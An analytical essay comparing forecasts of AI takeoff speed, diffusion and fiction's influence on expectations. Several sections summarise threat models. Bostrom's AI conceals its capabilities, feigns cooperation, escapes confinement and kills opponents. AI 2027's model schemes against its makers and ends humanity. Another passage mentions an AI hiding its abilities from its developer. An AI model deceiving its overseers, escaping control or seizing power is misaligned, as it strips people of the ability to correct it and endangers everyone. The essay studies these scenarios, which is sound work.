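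"AI as Normal Technology" argues that deployment, which gives people access to a product, is only one step in diffusion. Diffusion also depends on how long people use the product and what they use it for. The paper cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. It puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. The estimate predates the agents that firms were adopting in 2026, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

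Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples can support the opposite conclusion. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. GPT-5 then began choosing between models automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Most users had ignored a better product for months, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI removed the obstacle with one update. Obstacles that a developer can remove by redesigning a product may not last long, though legal ones, such as a requirement for a doctor's signature, are much harder to remove.

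### AI that helps install itself

A sufficiently capable AI might be able to reorganise a workplace around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. It could read a company's manuals, connect its old databases, retrain its staff and learn the job from experience. Sarma and colleagues present this as a central argument for fast diffusion after human-level AI, since the AI would then supply much of the skilled labour needed to adopt it. Competition between firms and between countries would give people a strong reason to let AI do this work.

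People currently do much of the work of building AI into products. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the farm-equipment maker John Deere use OpenAI's models in their products. Human-level AI could do the computer-based parts of that job, and copies of it could help thousands of customers at once. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start, with no existing operations to rebuild, and older firms would have to adapt or lose customers to them.

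Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. An AI could draft a modernisation plan in an afternoon, but officials would still have to agree on it, pay for it and keep aircraft safe during the change.

Both sides seem right about different parts of the economy. AI could quickly reduce the cost of software work, training and planning, so it might spread through advertising or accounting in a few years rather than the decades it would once have taken. It can do less about licensing, legal responsibility and public trust. Where these matter, a more capable AI could even meet more resistance, because more people would stand to lose their jobs.

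### Faster inside AI companies

A fast takeoff requires only that a handful of AI companies use AI in their own research, not that hospitals and airports adopt it. These companies face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, because their employees understand the technology, they can test most code before relying on it, and they don't need anyone's permission to reorganise their work. Anthropic reports that it already leaves about a quarter of its research and development largely to AI, while most American firms don't use AI.

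Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own design, would lead to superintelligence. They think the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI would remain. They also think the field is nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it.

The argument from slow diffusion is much stronger for deploying AI than for building it. Hospitals that adopt AI slowly don't prevent a company from finding a more efficient training method. Limited compute and slow training runs might, but those obstacles are within AI research and don't depend on how many other businesses use AI. Slow diffusion could hold back AI research indirectly, by reducing the money and real-world experience that developers get from customers. So far money has not been the constraint, because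 AI revenue has grown so quickly.

### When capability and diffusion separate

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often confuse. First, an AI system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Later, people use that capability in widely available products. Later still, the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

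The report by Sarma and colleagues reviews other people's research, and language models wrote most of the first draft, so it is more useful as a summary of the disagreement than as new evidence. It treats the speed of diffusion and the speed of takeoff as separate questions, because AI research could accelerate inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, since developers can distribute software almost instantly.

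The gradual picture assumes that people put each large improvement in AI to use, and see its effects, before the next one arrives. If a bank takes three years to install an AI system and a much better system comes out every six months, the bank is always several generations behind. The bank's experience is then a poor guide to the newest system, including how that system might fail. Christiano's four-year doubling of output might not happen before the one-year doubling, because the weaker systems that should have caused it would be obsolete before most firms had learned to use them.

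Governments that watched only economic figures would also have less warning. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour and education policy can respond to visible economic changes, while safety policy should respond to what AI can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring conclusion from slow diffusion. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, so society has many opportunities to intervene after a system is built. This is convincing for job losses, which can't happen until employers use the technology, but less so for cyberattacks, since AI agents have already broken into outside systems during tests.

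Very capable AI could be in wide public use while the economy has barely changed. Several companies might announce systems that outperform the best people at nearly all mental work, and hundreds of millions of people might talk to them every day. Patients would still wait for a doctor's signature, most factories would run as they had the year before, and economic growth would look ordinary. Many people would probably take the ordinary growth as proof that the companies were exaggerating.

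Two claims of the bunker picture still hold in this case. The jump can be quick, because AI companies don't have to wait for their customers to catch up. The outside world has also changed little in how it works and what it produces, although people know the technology exists. It is no longer true that one project is alone and far ahead, since rival companies sell systems of similar ability. It is also no longer true that the project does its inventing inside, because a company that operates openly can send its designs to any laboratory or factory willing to test them, though it has to wait for the results as anyone would.

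## What forecasts say about the first months

Because AI can improve much faster than people adopt it, a forecast of the first months after human-level AI has to describe both the leading project and the world around it. Few do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the stages of an AI takeover but doesn't date them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), written for Forethought, estimates how many years of progress better software could compress into one year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects.

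The table compares the four accounts. The *AI 2027* column follows the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| | Bostrom | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Davidson and Houlden | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | AI gets better at designing AI than its programmers | AI codes better than the company's best engineer (March 2027) | AI can do all AI research | No single event |
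| One month, inside | Superintelligent if takeoff is fast, and hiding its plans | Work on algorithms goes four times as fast | No estimate | No estimate |
| One month, outside | Nothing unusual | The public doesn't know | No estimate | Little change |
| Six months, inside | No date given | AI outperforms every human AI researcher | No estimate | No estimate |
| Six months, outside | No date given | A cheaper version is on sale, and firms hire few new programmers | No estimate | Little change |
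| One year, inside | No date given | Superintelligence advises senior officials | 60% chance of over three years' progress, 20% of over ten | No estimate |
| One year, outside | No date given | Output is growing very fast | No estimate | Little change |
| Three years, inside | No date given | AI runs a robot economy | No estimate | No estimate |
| Three years, outside | No date given | Hardly anyone does useful work | No estimate | Gradual adoption, with decades to go |

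### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom divides an AI takeover into four phases:

1. Programmers build an AI that can improve itself a little but still depends on them.
2. The AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers and improves itself until it is superintelligent.
3. It prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, conceals how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have sealed it in, it might talk them into giving it internet access or hack its way out.
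4. Once it is too strong to stop, it acts openly, and may begin by killing everyone who could interfere.

The third phase resembles the bunker picture, because the outside world sees nothing unusual. But here the AI keeps the secret from the people in the building too. Bostrom doesn't say how long this phase lasts. A covert phase of a weekend or of five years would fit his account, so a quiet year would be little evidence against the account.

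Kokotajlo and colleagues in effect put dates on a similar sequence. Their AI starts working against its makers in September 2027 and attacks in mid-2030. It prepares in secret for almost three years during an enormous economic boom, so an AI can hide its plans while it visibly transforms the world.

### *AI 2027*, from coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* measures takeoff from the arrival of a "superhuman coder". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder and is efficient enough that the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. The forecast has three further milestones and estimates how much AI speeds up work on algorithms by each one.

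| Milestone | In the story | Median forecast (80% range) | Speed-up | What the public knows in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Agent-3, March 2027 | Assumed for March 2027 | 5 | Nothing until OpenBrain sells a smaller version in July |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Agent-4, August–September 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | Nothing until a leak in October |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Agent-5, November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | Little about the system itself |
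| Superintelligence | Agent-5, December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | Officials can use it, and the public can by mid-2028 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast each step by estimating how long people would need without AI help or extra training compute, then working out how much AI would shorten that time. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher might take people four years, which becomes about ten months at five times the speed and two months at 25 times. Their simulation raises the speed gradually from five to 25 times and gives about four months. They also allow a 15% chance that this step takes no time because the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

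The forecast speed-ups in research are much smaller than the growth in the workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding by about 100 times but research by only five times, because teams would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. In the story, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies that each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits the overall research speed-up to about 50 times.

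The later steps are close to guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. Their median forecast puts superintelligence about 13 months after the superhuman coder, compared with nine months in the AI 2027 story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, counts from human-level AI instead. It has AI passing that level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, which would be a fast takeoff by any of the usual definitions except Bostrom's.

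### What outsiders see in the story

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain stops releasing its best model in January 2027, two months before the takeoff period begins. It keeps Agent-2 inside the company, partly because the model could survive on its own if it escaped. About 200 employees, 50 American officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI Security Institute does not, because its agreement to see models before deployment covers only models released outside the company, under OpenBrain's definition of deployment.

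In July the company announces that it has reached human-level AI and starts selling Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Many new apps and games come out. The public now knows that very powerful AI exists, but its idea of the best system is months out of date. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. By then AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

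This differs from the Omegas' world in *Life 3.0*. OpenBrain has customers and a contract with the Pentagon, and its Chinese rival, which stole Agent-2 in February, is only two or three months behind. The most dramatic physical changes also come after superintelligence. In 2028, American and Chinese factories planned by AI and built by people start making robots, and by the end of the year they produce a million a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could buy from the human economy.

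In AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a committee of company leaders and officials votes in October 2027 on whether to keep using OpenBrain's model Agent-4. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and a successor to Agent-4 eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending it votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, though this model speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. The committee later uses an obedient superintelligence mostly for good and releases it to the public. In both endings people can still affect the pace seven months into the takeoff, which they couldn't do if it lasted a weekend.

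### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden think that once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. They measure progress at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from more compute, but assume that software alone produces it. If about half of past progress came from software, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, three years of total progress would require about six years of software improvement at the recent rate.

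*AI 2027* describes much faster progress than Davidson and Houlden's central estimate. In its story, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A year at that pace would bring 52 years of software progress, or roughly 26 years of total progress. That falls within the range of outcomes to which Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance.

Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to describe what a very large gain in software efficiency might look like. Their example is a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers as good as the top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. If its software became a million times as efficient, the company might have 30 million AI researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The increases in number and speed account for a 4,000-fold gain, and the rest would make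 each AI more capable. An AI's lead over the best human expert would be about three times as large as that expert's lead over a typical one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

These forecasts don't estimate what would happen outside the company. Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes two possibilities by progress in physical technology, such as batteries and spacecraft. In a fast takeoff, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology improves only slightly. Superintelligence then produces centuries of inventions in months or less. In a slow takeoff, AI can't speed itself up that much until machines also make the chips and equipment it needs. Physical progress then accelerates earlier, and the world becomes unrecognisable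 over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who don't worry about AI expect neither, and think automated science would speed up research only modestly.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Some of the scenario's economic predictions for 2025 were good. In the scenario, AI companies' revenue triples and annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled from its 2024 level of $6 billion, according to Sherwood News, and the four largest American technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment, as Mint (February 2026) reported in *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex*. The scenario's leading company also reaches a valuation of $1 trillion, but OpenAI was still at $852 billion in March 2026.

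In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the predictions they had made in the AI 2027 scenario. They found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, which moves the date from March 2027 to March 2028.

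By then, AI Futures Project had already replaced its model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Most of the change came from a better estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, not from disappointing news. Lifland's own median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

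Lifland had also become less confident in a fast takeoff. In the April 2025 forecast, the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year. In December, he gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The two forecasts don't use quite the same starting point, and the earlier one assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive unusually early. Even so, the nine-month takeoff in the story had gone from somewhat fast to clearly fast relative to his expectations.

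The forecast dates then moved closer again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. One reason was that new results led them to lower their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. These medians are a poor basis for planning around a particular year, since they moved by about a year and a half in one quarter.

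### Criticism of the model

Much of the criticism concerns the original model's assumption about how time horizons grow. In some of its simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many take 50 months in total, at which point the modeled time horizon is infinite. The blogger titotal, a physicist, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this makes the starting point almost irrelevant, since even an absurdly short initial time horizon would delay the superhuman coder by only a few years.

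AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) says that Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, which lengthened his timelines somewhat. The December model still allows doublings to get faster. The argument given for this is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point, but users can also choose ordinary exponential growth. The argument shows at most that the curve has to bend upwards eventually, not that it has started to.

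Ord makes a related point about models of intelligence explosions. In the usual equations, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. He shows that this isn't true in general. If A is AI capability and its rate of growth is A log A, then

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. The first months might look the same under either equation, but the equations would differ in how long the acceleration could continue.

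Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential takeoff models and compare their predictions with what happens, as researchers do with climate models. Kokotajlo and Lifland's grading of their own work is a start, but it covers the period before takeoff, for which there are data, and not the 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups that produce the short takeoff.

### What AI researchers expect

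In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The median chance that AI would dramatically increase the pace of technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years and 80% within 30.

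Respondents to the 2023 survey assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, and in less than five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. Just over half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, including 29% who called this likely or quite likely.

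These answers suggest that most AI researchers consider a fast takeoff possible but not the most likely outcome. They are hard to compare with *AI 2027*, though, because the survey measures takeoff from a much later point. A machine that does every task better than people is already beyond human-level AI, so part of the takeoff would be over by then. The respondents also thought such machines were a long way off, with a median date of 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116, although the two milestones are much closer in meaning than the 69-year gap suggests. Changes in wording alone moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

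Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle. They disagreed about what happens next and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

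Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep to themselves any AI that could do AI research, and 20% expected a public release. The abstract gives a higher figure for the first group, 17 of the 25. The most common reason for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Ten people also mentioned that compute is scarce, and a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. A startup founder gave a reason to release it, which was that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do so.

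The sample probably overstates how seriously AI researchers take these scenarios. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been more interested in the subject than those who declined. Seven participants came through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of how people close to the work think about these scenarios than of how many hold each view.

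### A clock with no clear start

AI may reach human level years apart in different fields, so there may be no single "first month" of takeoff. If takeoff in a field starts when AI matches a good specialist, it may have already started in parts of mathematics but not in laboratory biology.

Even the AI in *AI 2027* develops unevenly. Agent-1 can recall more facts than any person but does poorly at video games it hasn't played, and some people briefly remain better than Agent-5 at niche skills after it becomes superintelligent. This unevenness makes it hard to tell when an AI is generally as clever as a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly avoid the problem by starting from a particular job, since it is easier to check whether a company still needs its programmers.

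Cotra points out that the choice of starting point also distorts comparisons between forecasters. People who expect human-level AI within a year or two often mean something weaker by it than others do, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff. Suppose two forecasters agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2031. If one counts from 2027, when they expect a system that can do most office work, and the other counts from 2030, when they expect one that can do all of it, the first will report a takeoff of four years and the second a takeoff of one.

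### Observations that could separate the accounts

Four measurements could narrow the disagreement within a year, even if nobody agrees on when the clock starts.

One indicator of takeoff speed is the time between generations of AI, together with how much each improves on the last. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, and Agent-5 arrives two months after that. If AI did most of the research but developers still needed three months or more for each major training run, and the gains were no larger than before, the scenario's pace would look much less likely. Version numbers are a poor guide because a company can give a small update a new name.

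If *AI 2027* is right, the gap between a company's best internal system and its best product should also grow. In its scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-5 for more than half a year before releasing it, far longer than the six weeks or so that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to itself. A delay that long would be a warning sign, although a company can also hold a model back for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, without using it to speed up research.

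Sarma and colleagues suggest revising forecasts of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If Anthropic's figure of 26% kept rising at its recent rate of five percentage points a month, it would reach 50% around January 2027. The speed of research is the more important test. If AI did 90% of the work and algorithms still improved at the old rate, Davidson and Houlden's estimates would look too high. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why the obstacles they describe hadn't slowed progress if it became five times as fast.

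Cotra's slow takeoff should produce visible gains in factories, energy and materials before AI can do all of science, so growth outside the AI industry would distinguish it from the other accounts. Ordinary growth would fit both the early months of a fast takeoff and Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of adoption, so telling those two apart also requires measuring the pace of research inside AI companies. If that research becomes several times faster while the rest of the economy grows by its usual 3%, a fast takeoff becomes more likely. If neither speeds up, Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support. None of these measurements would rule out Bostrom's covert phase, because an AI hiding its abilities could make its developer's figures too low.

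## What stories leave out and how they shape expectations

Most people came across superhuman machines in films and novels long before they read a forecast about them. The bunker picture is familiar from fiction, but few well-known stories contain all four of its claims. The table shows which of these claims appear in three stories about an isolated machine and three in which artificial minds are on sale or widespread.

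| Work | Quick jump | One project alone and far ahead | Inventing happens inside | Outside world little changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Yes | No, the Soviet Union has an equal | Partly | Yes, at first |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a laboratory and the internet | Yes, for about two years |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | No | Yes | Yes, but a person does it | Yes |
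| *R.U.R.* (1920) | No | Yes, one firm has the formula | Yes, but people do it | No |
| *Her* (2013) | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| *Accelerando* (2005) | No, it takes decades | No | No | No |

*Colossus* has the most literal bunker. The American government gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer that sits inside the Rocky Mountains and has its own reactor. The computer's first message warns that another system exists. American intelligence had noticed a large Soviet project but hadn't found out what it was. The two machines begin by exchanging simple multiplications and soon move on to mathematics that nobody can follow. This jump is quick, but neither project is alone. Colossus wins because its makers gave it missiles, not because it invents anything, and it fires one when they cut its link to the Soviet machine. When it wants a larger computer complex, people have to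 build it on Crete, after moving the island's 500,000 inhabitants.

*Transcendence* comes closest to the full bunker picture. Terrorists attack several AI laboratories at once, which removes some of the competition. The wife of a dying scientist then uploads his mind to a computer. Over two years, the uploaded mind develops new medicine, energy and nanotechnology at an underground site in a remote desert town. The site isn't sealed, however. The uploaded mind has been on the internet since before his wife chose the town, and he has equipment and people to work with. The film skips most of the two years, so it leaves out the failed experiments that the work would have involved.

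*Ex Machina* has a secret AI project but no takeoff. The head of a search engine company builds humanlike robots in his secluded house. His latest, Ava, is about as clever as a person and never redesigns herself. He plans to replace her with a better model, as he did with the earlier ones, but only he knows that those earlier models exist.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" to English, a factory on an island sells artificial workers all over the world. By the time the robots rebel, people depend on them for labour and war. One firm keeps the formula to itself, as in the bunker picture, but its robots have transformed the world outside, and they don't design better versions of themselves.

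In *Her*, anyone can buy an operating system with a mind of its own. These systems outgrow their users within months and leave together, so the takeoff is fast and public. The economy has hardly adjusted, though. The main character still makes a living writing personal letters for strangers, a job his operating system could do in seconds. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* follows one family through several generations in a set of linked stories, while AI and uploaded minds remake the economy and eventually the solar system.

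### Why drama prefers a single machine

Money is one reason films use an isolated laboratory. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, kept the budget as small as he could to keep his creative freedom. It came to about $15 million, and principal photography took six weeks, two of them at a hotel in Norway. That budget suits a story about four people in one house. Showing a dozen competing companies would take many more actors and sets, and the audience would have to remember who worked for whom.

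A single machine also gives the audience one opponent to understand, and a short takeoff gives the story a climax. In a slow takeoff, the decisive event might be a change in the price of office software, and no character would realize this at the time. Stross covered a longer period by writing separate stories about different generations, but a two-hour film can't easily do this.

The things writers leave out happen to support the bunker picture. If a story has no rival projects, its one project looks alone and far ahead. The machine seems to come from nowhere if there were no earlier versions, and it can't have changed anything outside the bunker if it had no customers. Real researchers spend much of their time on failed experiments, so leaving those out makes the jump to superintelligence look quick and the inventing look easy.

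Stories usually leave out suppliers too, but even the pretend supercomputer in *Colossus* needed a large supplier that knew about the project. The Control Data Corporation lent the production real computers worth $4.8 million, more than twice the film's budget, in return for having its name on screen.

None of this makes the four claims false. Writers would have the same reasons to tell the story this way whether or not a lone machine was the most likely outcome, so the number of such stories is not evidence for or against the bunker picture.

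### Reasoning from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made a more general version of this point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Some defended the comparison by saying that nobody was claiming the films were true, and that the writers had at least tried to imagine the future. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

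His first objection is that authors choose events because they make a good story, so a collection of stories isn't a fair sample of what could happen. Authors also have to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 20% chance and spread the rest over ten others.

A story can do damage even if everyone knows it is invented. If a conversation about AI starts with *The Terminator*, people argue over whether robots will hate humanity and never ask why they are discussing that possibility rather than others. Yudkowsky also thought that people cite films almost as if they were historical cases. Someone might claim, based only on a film scene, that a computer would never be foolish enough to let its makers switch it off.

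Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, but his argument against treating fiction as evidence applies to both sides. A person can make that mistake by expecting a lone machine because of *Colossus*, or years of helpful talking assistants because of the first half of *Her*. Yudkowsky still uses stories. *That Alien Message*, the source of his falling apple example, is largely a short story. He uses it to illustrate an argument about fast thinkers, but the argument has to hold up without the story.

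### Experiments on detail and imagination

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the classic experiments on whether detail makes an event seem more likely. In one, they questioned 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow.

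The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in both cases. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion apparently made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. No participant saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction.

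A similar effect could make the bunker picture more convincing. The claim that one company will gain control of the world sounds far-fetched. It may sound more plausible with a secret team, a guarded server room and a launch on a Friday morning, although each added detail can only make the whole story less probable.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining something can affect behaviour too. They described the benefits of cable television to one group of householders in Arizona and asked another group to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of the second group later subscribed,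 compared with 20% of the first.

Imagining something can also make it seem less likely, if it is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked some students to imagine catching an invented disease and others only to read about it. Compared with the readers, students who tried to imagine the disease thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely when the symptoms were vague or internal, such as an inflamed liver. Ten years of cheaper software and reorganised offices is harder to picture than a computer inside a mountain, so people asked to imagine a gradual takeoff might come away believing in it less.

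This extrapolates from small, old studies of elections, television and illness. Many later experiments have replicated the conjunction effect, but they don't show how strongly it affects beliefs about AI.

### Studies of AI stories

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people with certain attitudes may choose such films. Young and Carpenter got better evidence of cause by reminding some respondents, chosen at random, of popular culture before asking for their opinions. The reminder strengthened the pattern among the heaviest consumers of science fiction but had no general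 effect across all respondents.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and sorted their themes into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope that machines will free people from work is paired with the fear that people will become useless. Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal then asked 1,078 people in Britain how they felt about these eight ideas. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. Many respondents also felt they had no influence over how AI developed. None of the eight ideas was about how quickly AI would develop.

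In newer experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

None of these studies measured how long people expect a takeoff to last, and apparently no published experiment has. The belief that films have taught the public to expect a fast takeoff is therefore a guess. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving some readers a bunker story, others a story about a gradual takeoff of the same length and quality, and a third group something unrelated. They could then ask everyone how likely superintelligence is within a year of human-level AI, and ask again a month later.

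Stories may shape experts' expectations too. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite research showing that people without technical training rely on metaphors and "folk theories" to make sense of AI. They argue that much of the disagreement among specialists about whether AI will transform society also happens at this level, because knowledge of today's systems can't settle what future ones will do. Their history of the debate prominently features Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who declared in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was inevitable and that how it would come about wasn't important.

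### Four claims at once

A detailed story can mislead people about how likely it is. Suppose someone gives each of the bunker picture's four claims a 60% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. Someone who finds each claim more likely than not should then be fairly confident that at least one is false.

But the claims aren't independent. A quick jump gives rivals less time to catch up and the world less time to change. In the table, where all the numbers are invented, each claim is more likely if the earlier ones are true.

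| Claim | Chance if the claims above it are true | Chance that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| The jump is quick | 60% | 60% |
| One project is alone and far ahead | 90% | 54% |
| It does its inventing inside | 80% | 43% |
| The outside world is still little changed | 80% | 35% |

The result is now 35%, almost three times as high, without requiring more confidence in any claim taken alone. The chance that one project is far ahead could still be 60% overall if it is 90% after a quick jump and 15% after a slow rise (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6). If four claims each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true can be anything from 0 to 60%, depending on how they are related.

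Some steps may make later ones less likely. A very quick jump leaves little time to test a new battery, so it might reduce the chance of inventing things inside the bunker. If the third figure in the table were 20% instead of 80%, the chance of the whole picture would fall to about 9%. Anyone who multiplies probabilities to dismiss or defend a scenario first has to explain how each step affects the probability of the next.

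The same arithmetic applies to the gradual picture, which is also a combination of claims, so showing that one detailed story is improbable doesn't make another probable. Four claims that can each be true or false give 16 combinations. If the bunker picture has a 35% chance, the other 65% is spread over 15 alternatives, and any one of them, including the gradual picture, may be less likely than the bunker.

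### Scenarios written as forecasts

Some researchers write stories as a way of forecasting. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by describing the next few months and then asking what would follow. They discarded several drafts and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. They first wrote the ending in which the company keeps racing, and then added a more hopeful one.

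This method has advantages over a list of probabilities. The writer has to decide how many chips the company has, who knows about the new model and what the Chinese government does next, which makes contradictions between the answers visible. A reader can point to the first step that seems wrong. Forecasters can grade dated predictions afterwards, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with theirs for 2025. Stories also attract readers whom few technical reports on takeoff reach. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an interviewer that he had read the scenario.

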